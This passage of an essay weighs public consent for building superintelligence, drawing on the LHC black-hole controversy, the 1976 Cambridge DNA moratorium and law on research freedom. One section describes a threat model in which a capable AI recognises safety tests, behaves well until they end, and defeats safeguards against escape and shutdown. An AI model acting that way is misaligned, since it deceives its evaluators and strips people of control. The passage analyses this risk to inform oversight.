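Fernandez and Rodrik also assume that voters know how the reform will turn out overall and are unsure only about their own share. This assumption fits the effect of AI on jobs fairly well. An accountant might oppose advanced AI because she can't tell whether she will be among the people it makes richer. But the assumption doesn't fit the fear of extinction, where everyone would lose, so there would be no hidden majority of winners.

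### The reversal test

In one study, researchers offered Californian electricity customers six combinations of price and reliability. Among customers used to reliable power, 60.2% preferred what they had, and only 5.7% chose the cheaper, less reliable service that another group was getting. In that other group, 58.3% preferred their own unreliable service and 5.8% wanted the more reliable one. The two groups' tastes are unlikely to have matched their power supplies so closely by chance.

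In *The Reversal Test*, Bostrom and Ord (2006) cite this study as evidence of status quo bias and propose a way to detect the bias in an argument. Their example is human intelligence. If someone thinks safely raising it would make the world worse, Bostrom and Ord ask whether lowering it would make the world better. Someone who rejects both changes must believe today's level is better than anything slightly above or below it. That would be quite a coincidence, so they should explain why they believe it.

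Someone who prefers the status quo may have a good reason. Bostrom and Ord accept that the difficulty of switching can outweigh the benefits, as it might if the United States adopted the metric system, and that a small possible gain may not justify the risk of a large loss. Their reversal test only shifts the burden of proof to the person defending the status quo.

Applying the reversal test to AI means asking people who oppose superintelligence whether they would like AI to be less capable than it is now. Some would, and they pass. The Statement's signatories pass too, because they don't claim that today's AI is the best possible. They would let AI tools keep improving and stop only at superintelligence. They need a reason for stopping there, and theirs is that people might lose control. Superintelligence would also be a very large change, and Bostrom and Ord concede that their test is less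 conclusive for such changes, because a wide range is more likely to contain a best point somewhere in the middle.

The test also applies to the companies' defenders. Someone who thinks slowing AI down would be harmful should say whether speeding it up would be good. If they think that would be reckless, they have to explain why the present pace, set by companies racing one another, happens to be about right. Anyone who wants to go faster passes the test, though their position may have other faults.

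Bostrom and Ord have a further test for people who object that a change is risky or disruptive. In their thought experiment, poison gets into the water supply and makes everyone slightly less intelligent, so doctors give people a permanent gene therapy that makes up for the loss. Years later the poison clears, and people start to become cleverer than they were before the accident. Hardly anyone would add more poison to prevent this. They infer that the therapy would have been a good idea even without the accident.

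A similar thought experiment applies to small improvements in AI. Suppose a fault in every computer chip made AI systems slightly worse, engineers made up for it with better software, and the fault then disappeared. Few people would sabotage the software to stop AI from becoming slightly better than before. But if this happened often enough, the disappearance of the next fault would produce a superintelligence that nobody was sure they could control. Many people would then want the software sabotaged, for reasons unrelated to a preference for the present.

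Bostrom and Ord, defending human enhancement, imagine a tribe of *Australopithecus*, an early relative of humans, debating whether to become as intelligent as modern people. The tribe couldn't have foreseen music, humour or literature. Supporters of superintelligence could say its benefits are just as hard to foresee. However, the tribe was deciding whether to become more intelligent itself, whereas AI companies want to build something more intelligent than people.

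### Dislike that lasted and trust that didn't

Europeans have had decades to get used to genetically modified food, and many still don't want it. In 2015, more than half of the European Union's member states used a new law to keep their farmers from growing modified crops. Fernandez and Rodrik's argument could explain part of this, since shoppers get no experience of food they never buy. But Europeans could also learn from the experience of Americans, who had been eating modified food for years.

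When Gallup asked Americans to judge 20 kinds of behaviour, they rated cloning humans and having affairs the most morally wrong, while most accepted IVF. Cloning and IVF both produce a child in an unfamiliar way, but people have warmed only to IVF, so they seem to be judging more than novelty. However, nobody has had the chance to get used to human cloning, so its unpopularity is weak evidence of how people would view it once they had experience of it.

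Some technologies that the public accepted were later banned because they harmed people. Oil companies began selling leaded petrol in 1923, and several American cities and states restricted it after refinery workers died of lead poisoning the following year. Sales soon resumed, and drivers around the world used it for decades while it damaged children's brains. Algeria became the last country to stop selling it for cars, in 2021. Builders liked asbestos because it doesn't burn, but its fibres cause cancers that can take decades to appear. Britain banned the last legal kinds in 1999.

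People eventually reversed both of these decisions, but it took most of a century, partly because the harm was slow to appear and partly because companies were making money. Even when approval can be reversed, the reversal may come too late for a great many people.

### Lists of mistaken fears

Pessimists Archive collects old warnings about new technologies. Such collections leave the misleading impression that the public is always wrong. People tend to stop using things that turn out to be terrible, so anyone who searches old newspapers for alarm about things we still use will mostly find exaggerated alarm.

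Suppose the public fears fifty inventions, of which thirty prove harmless and twenty harmful. The thirty stay in use, and the twenty disappear because governments ban them or companies give up on them. Someone who looks for past fears only among technologies still in use will find thirty, all mistaken, even though the public was right about twenty of the fifty. She will also miss the inventions that people welcomed and later regretted, because there was no early panic to record.

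No list of past technologies can include the worst possible mistake, an invention that killed everyone, because nobody would be left to write the list. People looking back will therefore always find that humanity survived its inventions, however lucky it was.

Some fears that look silly now were reasonable at the time. Early cars killed people at a rate no rich country would tolerate today. Cars became safer partly because people complained and governments responded with driving tests, traffic lights and seat belts. Developers who had to win a vote on superintelligence would have a similar reason to fix whatever frightened voters, if they could.

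## The Large Hadron Collider: a doomsday claim settled without a vote

The physicists behind the Large Hadron Collider (LHC) never had to win a vote, although some people believed it would destroy the Earth. The LHC is a 27-kilometre ring of magnets under the border between France and Switzerland, where protons collide at almost the speed of light. CERN, the European particle physics laboratory that owns it, first sent a beam around the ring in September 2008. Four years later physicists used it to find the Higgs boson, which they had sought for decades. A critic of requiring public consent could say that voters might have prevented that discovery because of a baseless fear.

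### What people feared

Each collision in the LHC releases about as much energy as two mosquitoes flying into each other, as Ellis, Giudice and colleagues explained in *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions* (2008). According to Einstein's theory, gravity between such tiny particles is far too weak to make a black hole. But some physicists had speculated that space has extra dimensions, which would make gravity much stronger at very short distances. If they were right, the LHC might produce microscopic black holes.

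Stephen Hawking had predicted that black holes give off radiation and shrink, so any that the LHC made should vanish before reaching the walls of the detector, but nobody had ever observed this radiation. According to *Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008), the worry grew after two physicists suggested in 2001 using colliders to test Hawking's theory, and critics began to ask whether anyone should rely on it for safety. If the theory was wrong, a black hole might settle inside the Earth and slowly consume it.

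Other people worried about strangelets. Ordinary matter contains two kinds of quark, called up and down. A strangelet would be a lump of matter that also contained a third kind, the strange quark. Physicists don't know whether strangelets exist, but if one were stable and negatively charged, it could attract atomic nuclei and convert them until the whole planet was strange matter.

Vacuum decay would be worse. Empty space may not be in its lowest energy state. If it isn't, a violent enough collision might start a bubble of the lower state, which would expand at the speed of light and destroy everything it reached.

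These fears were older than the LHC. Piet Hut and Martin Rees examined vacuum decay in 1983. Kent's *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* (2003) cites 1999 press coverage of the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC), a smaller machine on Long Island, New York. Walter Wagner, a retired radiation safety officer, went to court over RHIC in 1999 and over the LHC in 2008.

### The cosmic-ray argument

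CERN's main answer was that more energetic collisions than the LHC's already happen naturally. Cosmic rays, fast particles from space, hit the Earth all the time, and some of them collide with more energy than the LHC can produce. Ellis and his colleagues, who made up CERN's safety group, calculated that a square centimetre of the Earth's surface receives a cosmic ray of that energy only about once in 600,000 years. Over the Earth's whole surface and 4.5 billion years, that adds up to more than 3 × 10²² hits. About 10¹⁷ collisions were expected in each of the LHC's two main detectors, so the equivalent of the whole LHC programme had already happened about 100,000 times on Earth and about a billion times on the Sun.

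This nearly settles the matter for vacuum decay, because a bubble that started anywhere in the visible universe would have kept growing. The Earth's survival is weaker evidence about black holes. A cosmic ray hits a particle that is almost at rest, so whatever the collision makes continues forward at close to the speed of light and could cross the Earth in less than a twentieth of a second. In the LHC, two beams meet head-on and their motion largely cancels out, so some of the products might be slow enough for the Earth's gravity to hold. The Earth may therefore have survived all those cosmic rays only because any black holes they made flew straight through it.

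Giddings and Mangano (2008) addressed this objection in *Astrophysical implications of hypothetical stable TeV-scale black holes* by assuming, for the sake of argument, that Hawking was wrong and small black holes never evaporate.

Most black holes from such collisions would start with an electric charge, because the quarks that made them were charged. Charge slows a particle as it passes through matter. The Earth would stop charged black holes of up to about half the greatest mass the LHC could make, and the Sun would stop the heavier ones. The Earth and the Sun have survived for billions of years, so charged black holes must be harmless.

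A neutral black hole would pass through the Earth and even the Sun. Giddings and Mangano knew of no consistent theory in which a black hole could lose its charge without also evaporating, but they considered the possibility anyway by looking at white dwarfs. These burnt-out cores of stars pack roughly the mass of the Sun into a ball the size of the Earth. The heavier ones are dense enough to stop a fast neutral black hole, which would then consume the star from inside.

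How fast a black hole would grow depends on the distance at which the extra dimensions stop strengthening gravity. If that distance is less than about 20 nanometres, a black hole inside the Earth would grow so slowly that the Sun would die before the Earth was destroyed. If it is more than about 1.5 nanometres, black holes made by cosmic rays would have destroyed white dwarfs long ago, yet astronomers can see white dwarfs more than a billion years old. These ranges overlap, so every possible distance falls under at least one of the two arguments.

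Giddings and Mangano chose the least reassuring value for any figure they were unsure of, assuming that black holes would grow as fast as possible in the Earth and as slowly as possible in the stars. They also checked the result against even denser neutron stars and concluded that there was "no risk of any significance whatsoever". *Possibility of hypothetical stable micro black hole production* (Sokolov and Pshirkov, 2016) used the same approach to study a proposed collider with about seven times the LHC's energy.

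For strangelets, the safety group relied partly on RHIC, which had been running for years. Particles emerged from its collisions at an effective temperature of more than a trillion degrees, far too hot for a strangelet to hold together. The group compared the chance of making one to that of making an ice cube in a furnace. The LHC would be at least as hot, and its collisions would contain fewer of the protons and neutrons that strangelets need. The Moon's survival is further evidence, since it has no atmosphere to shield it from the heavy cosmic rays that have struck it for billions of years.

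### CERN reviews its own machine

CERN's management asked for the safety reviews. A panel of independent experts wrote the first in 2003. Five physicists wrote the second in 2008, and four of them worked in CERN's own theory division. One of those four, Mangano, co-wrote the black-hole paper that the second review relied on.

This doesn't make the paper wrong, and anyone with the training could check it. But if an oil company reviewed its own drilling this way, few people would trust the result.

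European governments had a say in the LHC. CERN's 20 member states governed it through a council in which each had one vote, as the law professor Eric Johnson explains in *The Black Hole Case* (2009). Germany's parliament also had its research service look into the black-hole fear, and Lübbert revised the resulting paper, *Das LHC-Projekt am CERN* (2008), five days before the first beam. But voters in Brazil or Nigeria had no representative on the council, though the feared black hole would have swallowed them too. The United States helped pay for the machine but was only an observer, without a vote.

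### Rulings on jurisdiction and proof

Wagner and Luis Sancho, a Spanish science writer, sued in Hawaii in March 2008 under NEPA, the American law on environmental reviews. They wanted CERN to suspend operations until it had done more safety reviews, according to Fox News' *Doomsday machine lawsuit tossed out by judge*.

NEPA covers only "major federal actions". In *Sancho v. U.S. Department of Energy et al* (2008), Judge Helen Gillmor of the US District Court for the District of Hawaii noted that the United States had paid $531 million, less than a tenth of the construction cost, and had no authority over how CERN ran the machine. She ruled that this contribution was too small to give her jurisdiction, as ABA Journal reported, and dismissed the case on 26 September, sixteen days after the first beam had gone round the ring. The plaintiffs had also invoked Europe's precautionary principle,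 but she found that it wasn't part of American law. Another ruling in the case, in 2010, held that Wagner had also failed to show a "credible threat of harm", according to *LHC lawsuit case dismissed by US court* (Zyga, 2010).

The German article *Der Weltuntergang juristisch* mentions that opponents also complained to the European Court of Human Rights, but that didn't stop the collider either. Johnson found in late 2009 that jurisdictional problems had kept courts from ruling on the merits of any LHC lawsuit.

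In Germany, a woman took her case through the administrative courts and then to the Constitutional Court, which held on 18 February 2010 that her complaint was inadmissible because she had not substantiated it (Bundesverfassungsgericht, 2010). The provisions listed in the decision include the right to life and the freedom of research. According to *German fails to prove atom-smasher will end world* (2010), the judges found her "unable to give a coherent account of how her fears would come about" and noted that scientific opinion was overwhelmingly against her. Live Science's *Atom Smasher Won't Create Planet-Eating Black Hole, Court Says* reports that a later German ruling relied on the safety reports of 2003 and 2008, so that court took its physics from reviews that CERN had commissioned.

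CERN could run the LHC unless somebody persuaded a court to stop it. Wagner had to show a credible threat, and CERN started the machine while he was still trying. Under a consent requirement, the delay would have helped him, because CERN would have had to keep the machine off until it got consent.

Johnson sympathises with any judge who has to decide such a case. Every expert witness has a stake in it, either a career in physics or a fear of being killed. The best evidence is inside the black hole, where nobody can examine it. The usual method of weighing harms also fails. If a judge multiplies each harm by its probability, the end of the world outweighs the harm from almost any delay, so anyone who alleges a terrible enough disaster wins. She could avoid this by ignoring very small probabilities, but then the objector would always lose, even when the danger was real.

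Johnson proposes that judges, who can't settle the physics, examine the scientists' work and conduct instead. They would ask whether the theory might have weak foundations, whether somebody might have made mistakes, whether the people in charge were credulous or neglectful, and whether anything had biased them. A judge could learn a good deal about bias just from the list of people in CERN's safety group.

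### Kent on expected deaths

Adrian Kent, a theoretical physicist at Cambridge, was hardly hostile to physics, and CERN supported him financially while he wrote his paper. He accepted that the true risk of a strangelet disaster was zero if current theory was right, but he objected to what his colleagues considered a reassuring number.

Before RHIC started, one group of physicists calculated that the chance of its destroying the Earth over ten years was below 2 × 10⁻⁸, or one in 50 million, and called this a safe and stringent limit. Kent multiplied it by the six billion people then alive:

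2 × 10⁻⁸ × 6 × 10⁹ = 120

The limit therefore guaranteed only that the expected number of deaths was no more than 120. A second group's most cautious assumptions gave a limit of one in 100,000, or at most 60,000 expected deaths. The group's first draft had a limit ten times weaker and referred to "a comfortable margin of error". The group withdrew that comment after Kent objected. By then, as Kent understood it, the American government had already approved the experiment, partly because of the first draft.

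The leader of the first group called it "absurd" to multiply the limit by the world's population. He was partly right, because the limit was an upper bound and the real risk could be far lower. But if someone offers an upper bound as proof of safety, it is fair to ask whether people would accept a risk that high. Kent doubted that any government would approve an experiment that was certain to kill 120 people.

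Kent also compared these limits with Britain's rules for nuclear waste, which allowed at most a one-in-a-million chance per year of killing about five people. Applying the same standard to a risk of killing everyone would require a chance below about 10⁻¹⁵ a year, and he argued that counting future generations might lower that threshold to 10⁻²². Applying such thresholds strictly might stop a lot of ordinary research. Kent replied that nobody had yet shown it would, and that more theoretical work could have lowered the upper limits on RHIC's risk considerably.

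Some people at the laboratories had proposed accepting any risk smaller than that of a large asteroid strike, about one in a billion a year. Kent thought this confused a natural danger with one that a few people were choosing for everyone else. If a factory killed 10,000 people a year who hadn't agreed to the risk, its owners could hardly defend themselves by pointing out that many more die of natural causes.

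Kent wanted the acceptable risk to be agreed on before an experiment was planned, with advice from experts who had no stake in the experiment. He thought policy on catastrophic risks should follow the majority's view of how bad it would be to lose future generations. On his approach, physicists would estimate the danger and the public would have a say in how much was too much, which is a far better use of voters than asking them to check calculations about white dwarfs.

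### When the argument itself is wrong

Ord and his colleagues pointed out that a safety report gives the chance of disaster only if its reasoning is sound. They write X for the disaster and A for the argument's being sound:

P(X) = P(X|A) P(A) + P(X|not A) P(not A)

The first product covers the case where the argument holds, and the second covers the case where it fails. Suppose a report puts the risk at one in a billion (10⁻⁹). Suppose also that there is one chance in a thousand that the argument is flawed, and one chance in a thousand of disaster if it is. Then

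P(X) = 10⁻⁹ × 0.999 + 10⁻³ × 10⁻³ ≈ 10⁻⁶

The real risk is about one in a million, a thousand times higher than the report's figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility of a mistake.

Experts do make such mistakes. In 1954 the designers of an American hydrogen bomb overlooked a reaction in one of its ingredients, and it exploded with about twice the maximum force they had predicted. RHIC had been running for five years before Max Tegmark, who later organised the Statement on Superintelligence, and Nick Bostrom noticed a gap in its safety argument. The argument relied on the Earth having survived, but people can only find themselves on a planet that has survived, however rare such planets are. Tegmark and Bostrom closed the gap with other evidence and put the risk below 10⁻¹² a year.

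Mangano once spoke of odds below 10⁻⁴⁰ for a black-hole disaster at the LHC, according to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017). By Ord and his colleagues' reasoning, a number that small gives almost no information about the actual risk, because the chance that he had overlooked something was much greater.

Ord and his colleagues argue that dropping a pencil seems no more likely to cause a disaster than holding on to it, because no known mechanism connects a pencil with the end of the world. This is their answer to the objection that, by their logic, nobody could ever prove anything safe. They also accept that their own paper may be wrong. Even if there is a 90% chance that it is, the risk in the example would still be about one in ten million, a hundred times the report's figure.

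They praise Giddings and Mangano for giving several arguments, each of which matters only if the one before it fails. Even so, they don't think the safety report should be the last word, because nobody can measure the chance of disaster if the argument fails. For the LHC, that chance could be extremely small. Even if the white-dwarf argument were wrong, the Earth would be in danger only if extra dimensions of the right kind existed, black holes didn't evaporate and they somehow lost their charge. Suppose each of these had one chance in a hundred, independently of the others. If the white-dwarf argument had one chance in a thousand of being wrong, the total risk would be one in a billion, which amounts to six or seven expected deaths. Most physicists would put the odds of all three conditions holding much lower than one in a million, but the example shows how much the reassurance depends on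 guessed numbers.

### Would voters have stopped it?

Nobody held a referendum on the LHC, so there is no way to know how the public would have voted. The fluoridation votes suggest that the critics' worry is reasonable. Voters would have had to weigh a claim that the world might end against the search for a particle that few of them could describe. A cautious voter who saw a handful of dissenters on television and couldn't check the physics might well have voted no. That voter would have been wrong about the danger, and a majority voting the same way would have at least delayed the discovery of the Higgs boson.

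But a refusal might not have delayed the collider for very long. Giddings and Mangano needed nine months for their study, so if voters had refused in 2007 because nobody had dealt with slow black holes, CERN could have come back with an answer the following year. Voters might still not have been persuaded, since Portland rejected fluoride again after decades of reassurance.

The LHC is therefore a good argument against letting a popular vote decide a question of physics, but superintelligence differs in several ways. One is that CERN could point to billions of years of cosmic-ray collisions, while no natural process is known to have made a machine that outperforms people at everything. The closest equivalent would be evidence that other civilisations had built superintelligence and survived, and astronomers haven't found any.

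Physicists also agreed. CERN's safety group found no basis for concern, and the German judges could cite overwhelming scientific opinion. The LHC would have met the Statement's demand for a scientific consensus on safety, so a public refusal would have overruled the experts. AI researchers, by contrast, are divided. Hinton and Bengio want a ban, while researchers at the leading companies are trying to build superintelligence. But even the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic called for new limits in November 2026.

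*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) defends the principle that the worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it has to be before people should take a warning seriously. It answers the objection that this would prohibit almost anything by arguing that the claimed odds of an AI disaster are "very far from tiny". Those odds are rough judgements not based on large trials, but so were the warnings of the engineers who tried to stop the launch of the space shuttle *Challenger*.

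The last difference is what the machines are for. CERN built the LHC to study particles, and a black hole that destroyed the Earth would have been a by-product that required several unlikely things to be true at once. AI companies are trying to build a system more capable than any person, and that capability is what people fear. If the safety argument for the LHC had been wrong, probably nothing would have happened, whereas a mistake in the safety argument for a superintelligence could leave people with a system that could outthink them and that they couldn't control.

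Ord and his colleagues' formula shows how much this matters. The AI figures here are invented for illustration:

| | Risk if the argument is sound | Chance that it is flawed | Chance of disaster if it is flawed | Overall risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ord and colleagues' example | 1 in a billion | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | About 1 in a million |
| AI, with equally reliable reasoning | 1 in a billion | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10 | About 1 in 10,000 |
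| AI, with less reliable reasoning | 1 in a billion | 1 in 100 | 1 in 10 | About 1 in 1,000 |

In the last row, the expected number of deaths among eight billion people is about eight million, even though the company reports a risk of one in a billion.

### What AI's white dwarfs would be

The safety record of weaker AI models doesn't show what would happen if a model were strong enough to take control. An AI company could try to copy the cosmic-ray argument by pointing out that millions of people have used its weaker models without a catastrophe. But the critics objected that black holes from cosmic rays might be harmless to the Earth only because they pass through it too quickly. Similarly, weaker models might be harmless only because they are too weak to take control.

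Giddings and Mangano answered the objection by finding places, such as white dwarfs, where speed would have given no protection. AI researchers would need to find cases where a system left people in charge even though it was capable of taking control and had a real opportunity to do so. Testers could try to create a convincing imitation of such an opportunity, but a very capable system might recognise the test and behave well until it was over. The evidence from white dwarfs doesn't have this problem, because a star can't change its behaviour to mislead observers.

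Without such evidence, a company would have to combine several weaker arguments. It might show that the system couldn't get out of its computers, that people could switch it off, and that training had given it no tendency to resist. These arguments would help most if they failed for different reasons. But a system clever enough to defeat one safeguard may be able to defeat them all, so three arguments that each have a one-in-a-hundred chance of failing wouldn't necessarily reduce the risk to one in a million.

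Ord and his colleagues recommend that one team try to assess a risk objectively, that another try to show the danger is real, and that each criticise the other's work. An AI company could pay for both teams, but outsiders would have more reason to trust the result if the company didn't choose the members.

Even the best version of this would probably leave a risk far above Kent's limit of 10⁻¹⁵ a year. Somebody would then have to decide whether the benefits of superintelligence were worth, say, a one-in-a-thousand chance of killing everyone. Scientists' ability to estimate that chance doesn't entitle them to accept it on behalf of eight billion other people.

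## Recombinant DNA in Cambridge, 1976: popular control and the freedom of research

In 1976, the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, stopped biologists at Harvard and MIT from doing certain recombinant DNA experiments and asked a board of ordinary residents whether the work should go ahead. CERN, by contrast, never had to persuade the people who lived around its collider.

The experiments involved recombinant DNA, which scientists make by joining genetic material from different organisms, often to put a foreign gene into a bacterium. Supporters hoped it would lead to cheaper insulin, a better understanding of cancer and crops that take nitrogen from the air, according to The Harvard Crimson's *DNA There Is Time to Think* (1976), an opinion piece published while the board was sitting. Opponents feared that a modified bacterium would escape and spread a new disease.

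Biologists themselves had warned of the risks. In 1974 a group led by Paul Berg of Stanford asked researchers everywhere to put off the riskiest experiments, and the next year a conference at Asilomar, California, agreed on safeguards. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, then wrote guidelines with four levels of physical containment, from P1, an ordinary laboratory, to P4, for the most dangerous work. Harvard planned a new P3 laboratory.

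### Seven months in Cambridge

Mayor Alfred Vellucci, who had often fought with Harvard, learned about the laboratory from a newspaper. He held a hearing at City Hall on 23 June 1976, the day the NIH issued its guidelines. According to *From Controversy to Cure*, he wanted a two-year moratorium, and he asked the scientists at the hearing whether they ever exercised poor judgment. Some people in the packed room applauded when he went on to ask, "Do they ever have accidents?"

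After a second hearing on 7 July, the council voted 5–4 for a three-month "good faith" moratorium on experiments that needed P3 or P4 containment, as Science for the People's *Current Opinion* reported at the time. The council also created the Cambridge Experimentation Review Board, which had seven, eight or nine members, depending on the account. According to Cambridge Day, none of the members had done biological research, and they included a nun who worked as a nurse, a clerk at a typewriter ribbon company, a physician and a scholar of urban development.

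The board met twice a week for four months and ran itself like a jury. The Harvard Crimson's *Testing 'God's Law'* reports 75 hours of testimony from at least 35 people and another 25 hours of deliberation. The members concluded unanimously that the research could go ahead under rules slightly stricter than NIH's.

The report did not persuade Vellucci. When the council received it in January 1977, he tried to extend the ban by 90 days but had to settle for 30, according to Dalton's *DNA, Eventually*. The Harvard biologist George Wald, a Nobel laureate, also still opposed the research. But on 7 February, seven months after the moratorium began, the council passed an ordinance by nine votes to none. The Harvard Crimson's *DNA Is Here to Stay* reports that Vellucci voted for it after his own proposal for a ban had failed.

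Cambridge City Council's *Ordinance for the Use of Recombinant DNA Molecule Technology* (1977) applied the NIH guidelines to every recombinant DNA experiment in the city. NIH could enforce them only against institutions it funded, so a private company without NIH funding could otherwise have ignored them. Laboratories also had to write a safety manual, train their staff, test new organisms for resistance to common antibiotics, and try to find out whether the organisms were surviving in workers' intestines. Each institution's safety committee needed at least one outside member approved by a city health board.

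P3 experiments had to use EK2 bacteria, which were so weakened that no more than about one in 100 million should be able to perpetuate the foreign gene outside the laboratory. The city prohibited any experiment more hazardous than these. A new city committee would review every proposal and inspect the laboratories. Violators faced a fine of $200 a day, and the health commissioner could close the facility.

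### Interference or a working model

Some scientists saw this as political interference. In his 1978 essay *Limiting Science*, the MIT biologist David Baltimore argued that whoever decides which research to restrain will apply the ruling ideology of the day, and that such restraints are more likely to disrupt science in general than to stop the work they target. Harvard wanted Congress to set national standards, an early attempt to preempt local rules in a dispute over research. The Harvard Crimson's *Red Tape and DNA* attributes much of Harvard's determination to its friction with Cambridge.

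Critics could also object that Cambridge had added a veto point that was easier to create than to remove. Even if NIH later decided that an experiment needed less containment than it had required in 1976, the city's committee still had to approve the experiment. NIH did relax its rules within a few years, as researchers gained experience and no epidemic occurred.

The Cambridge rules hindered some research. In 1978 Walter Gilbert of Harvard wanted to clone the human insulin gene, which required P4 containment under the NIH rules. Cambridge prohibited P4 work, so his team borrowed a British military laboratory at Porton Down. The experiment failed because rat DNA had contaminated the samples, according to Stephen Hall's *Invisible Frontiers* (1987). Genentech, a Californian company, succeeded first by using synthetic genes, which the federal rules treated more leniently. Even without the ordinance,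 though, Gilbert would have had to find a P4 laboratory, and there were very few.

Defenders of the process thought the principle mattered more than the result. The board wrote that decisions about dangerous research "must not be adjudicated within the inner circles of the scientific establishment". The Harvard Crimson's *Town Gown Relations* called the council's action an important precedent for citizen control of science, although it hadn't stopped the work.

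The board is good evidence against the claim that people without scientific training will always refuse what they don't understand. Its members heard frightening warnings about escaped germs, from a Nobel laureate among others, and still said yes. But they had a hundred hours to study the question, and most voters in a referendum like those on fluoride would have given it an evening at most. Cambridge Day also reports that the scientists in favour had a more polished argument as well as better data. A jury could be won over by polish alone, and an AI company could afford to present a very polished case.

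In 1980 the council revived the board to study commercial manufacturing (McKibben, 1980, *City Committee Will Study Manufacture Using DNA*). The council amended the rules the next year. Vellucci was worried about red ants. The Harvard Crimson's *Council Extends Regulations on DNA* quotes Councillor Sandra Graham asking, "Why should we pay for the profits of private industry?"

Biogen, a company Gilbert had helped to found, opened laboratories in Cambridge in 1982. Hundreds of others followed, including Moderna, and the area around Kendall Square became one of the densest concentrations of biotechnology companies in the world. Defenders of the ordinance say it helped, because investors knew the rules and knew that residents had accepted them. That may be true, but companies also wanted to be near Harvard and MIT, and an equally successful industry grew up in the San Francisco area without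 such a moratorium. The case does show that a research centre can survive a seven-month pause and a set of local rules.

### What the law protects

Harvard and MIT complied with the ordinance, so no judge had to decide whether it violated a right to do research. The answer would depend on the country.

Article 15(3) of the International Covenant on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights commits states to respect the "freedom indispensable for scientific research". More than 170 countries have ratified the covenant, including China and Britain, but the United States, which signed it in 1977, has not. Article 4 lets a state limit the covenant's rights by law if the limits are compatible with the nature of those rights and promote the general welfare in a democratic society.

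In General Comment 25 (2020), the UN committee that monitors the covenant said this freedom should let researchers choose their aims and methods, work without undue influence, and withdraw from projects that offend their conscience. But the committee also wants states to take precautions against unacceptable harm before scientists are certain of it, especially where the harm would be serious and effectively irreversible. In controversial cases, it wants governments to publicise the risks so that society can decide, through informed public deliberation, whether they are acceptable. This comes closer to the Statement's demand for public buy-in than anything in the drug or nuclear power precedents. However, the committee's comments don't bind states, and it warns that precaution shouldn't hold back scientific progress.

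Under Article 13 of the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights, scientific research "shall be free of constraint", but Article 52 permits limits that are set out in law, are proportionate, and leave the essence of the freedom intact. The Charter also prohibits the reproductive cloning of human beings, so its drafters evidently thought free research was compatible with a ban on one particular goal.

Germany's protection is stronger on paper. Article 5(3) of its Basic Law makes research free and has no clause allowing legislators to limit it, so they may do so only to protect something else of constitutional rank, such as life or health. In 2010 the Constitutional Court upheld restrictions on genetically modified crops, including crops planted for research. It accepted that legislators could act while scientists were still unsure about the long-term effects. A referendum showing that most Germans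 disliked a line of research would not be enough by itself to justify restricting it.

The First Amendment protects speech, but the US Supreme Court has never decided whether that protection covers experiments. The law professor John Robertson argued in 1977 that it should, because a scientist can't publish results that the government has stopped her from obtaining. But a journalist also needs information before she can publish it, and that need doesn't entitle her to break into an office to get it.

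American courts distinguish laws aimed at ideas from laws aimed at conduct. In *United States v. O'Brien* (1968), the Supreme Court upheld the conviction of a man who burned his draft card in protest, because the government's reason for protecting the cards was unrelated to his message. By the same reasoning, a city could far more easily justify restricting an experiment to keep germs from escaping than to keep people from being upset by the findings. Software is partly speech and partly conduct. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a federal appeals court held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. A year later, in *Universal City Studios v. Corley*, another court allowed the government to regulate what a program does when somebody runs it.

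### Who should direct research

The strongest philosophical case against public direction of science comes from the chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi. In *The Republic of Science* (1962), he asked readers to imagine helpers assembling a huge jigsaw puzzle. If each works alone, they make little progress. If a supervisor directs them, they can only carry out what the supervisor has thought of. They do best when each watches the others and fits whatever piece has just become possible. Polanyi argued that scientists coordinate themselves in the same way, so outsiders can halt or damage science but can't steer it towards useful ends.

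He supported this with a mistake of his own. In January 1945 he and Bertrand Russell were on a BBC radio programme when someone asked about the practical uses of Einstein's theory of relativity. Neither could think of any, and a few months later the first atomic bomb exploded.

If two such men couldn't foresee the bomb, voters would hardly do better, so the story supports Polanyi's doubts about steering research by its expected results. It also means that scientists can't promise the public that their work is harmless. Superintelligence is unusual because the companies have already announced the result they intend. Voters can object to a machine that its makers say will outperform everyone without having to predict an unknown use of an abstract theory.

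Philip Kitcher thinks, as he writes in *Science, Truth, and Democracy* (2001), that research should serve the aims of the whole society. He calls science "well-ordered" when its agenda matches what citizens would choose after learning from experts and hearing one another's needs. He rejects "vulgar democracy," in which people vote on research by their first impressions. On his view, a snap referendum would be a poor way to decide about superintelligence, and so would leaving the decision to a few companies. The Cambridge board roughly approximated his ideal, though he meant it as a standard for judging research agendas and didn't expect anyone to hold the full discussion.

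Kitcher also draws on John Stuart Mill to ground the right to free inquiry in people's freedom to work out for themselves how to live. On this view, researchers can't invoke the right to defend work that would take that freedom from others. Yet Kitcher was wary of enforcing this limit by law. He was thinking of research into racial and sexual differences, where a ban might convince people that the government was hiding the truth. His worry applies less to AI, because a ban on a training run stops developers from building a machine and doesn't suppress a conclusion.

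Mark Brown and David Guston object to using the right to research to protect science from political debate. In *Science, Democracy, and the Right to Research* (2009), they prefer a republican idea of rights, as claims people make as members of a political community, to the liberal idea of rights as safeguards against interference. They argue that everyone has a general right to inquire, but that this right doesn't automatically cover every scientific project. In their view, a scientist who claims it is making a political argument, and other citizens may reply, including by asking what the research contributes to democracy.

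Brown and Guston's account could leave unpopular researchers without a right when they have lost the political argument and need it most. Someone studying police violence in a town that admires its police shouldn't have to show that her neighbours approve. Brown and Guston could answer that her work helps people govern themselves, whether or not they like it. That answer works well for her, but a court would find it hard to apply to mathematics, which has no particular bearing on democracy.

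### From a theorem to a product

A public veto on superintelligence could apply to any of four activities.

A veto over theoretical research would infringe a protected freedom under every account above. Someone who proves a theorem about how machines learn is thinking and writing, which endangers nobody. The Statement includes no such veto, because the prohibition it proposes is on development.

Publishing is nearly as well protected. In 1979 an American judge ordered the magazine *The Progressive* not to print an article on how hydrogen bombs work, but the government dropped the case after similar material appeared elsewhere. A paper describing a new training method would be ordinary speech. Researchers may also learn something from a trained model's weights, the numbers that make it work, but anyone with enough chips can run them, so releasing the weights of a dangerous model is closer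 to handing out a machine than to describing one. A ban on releasing them could therefore be lawful even if a ban on the paper was not.

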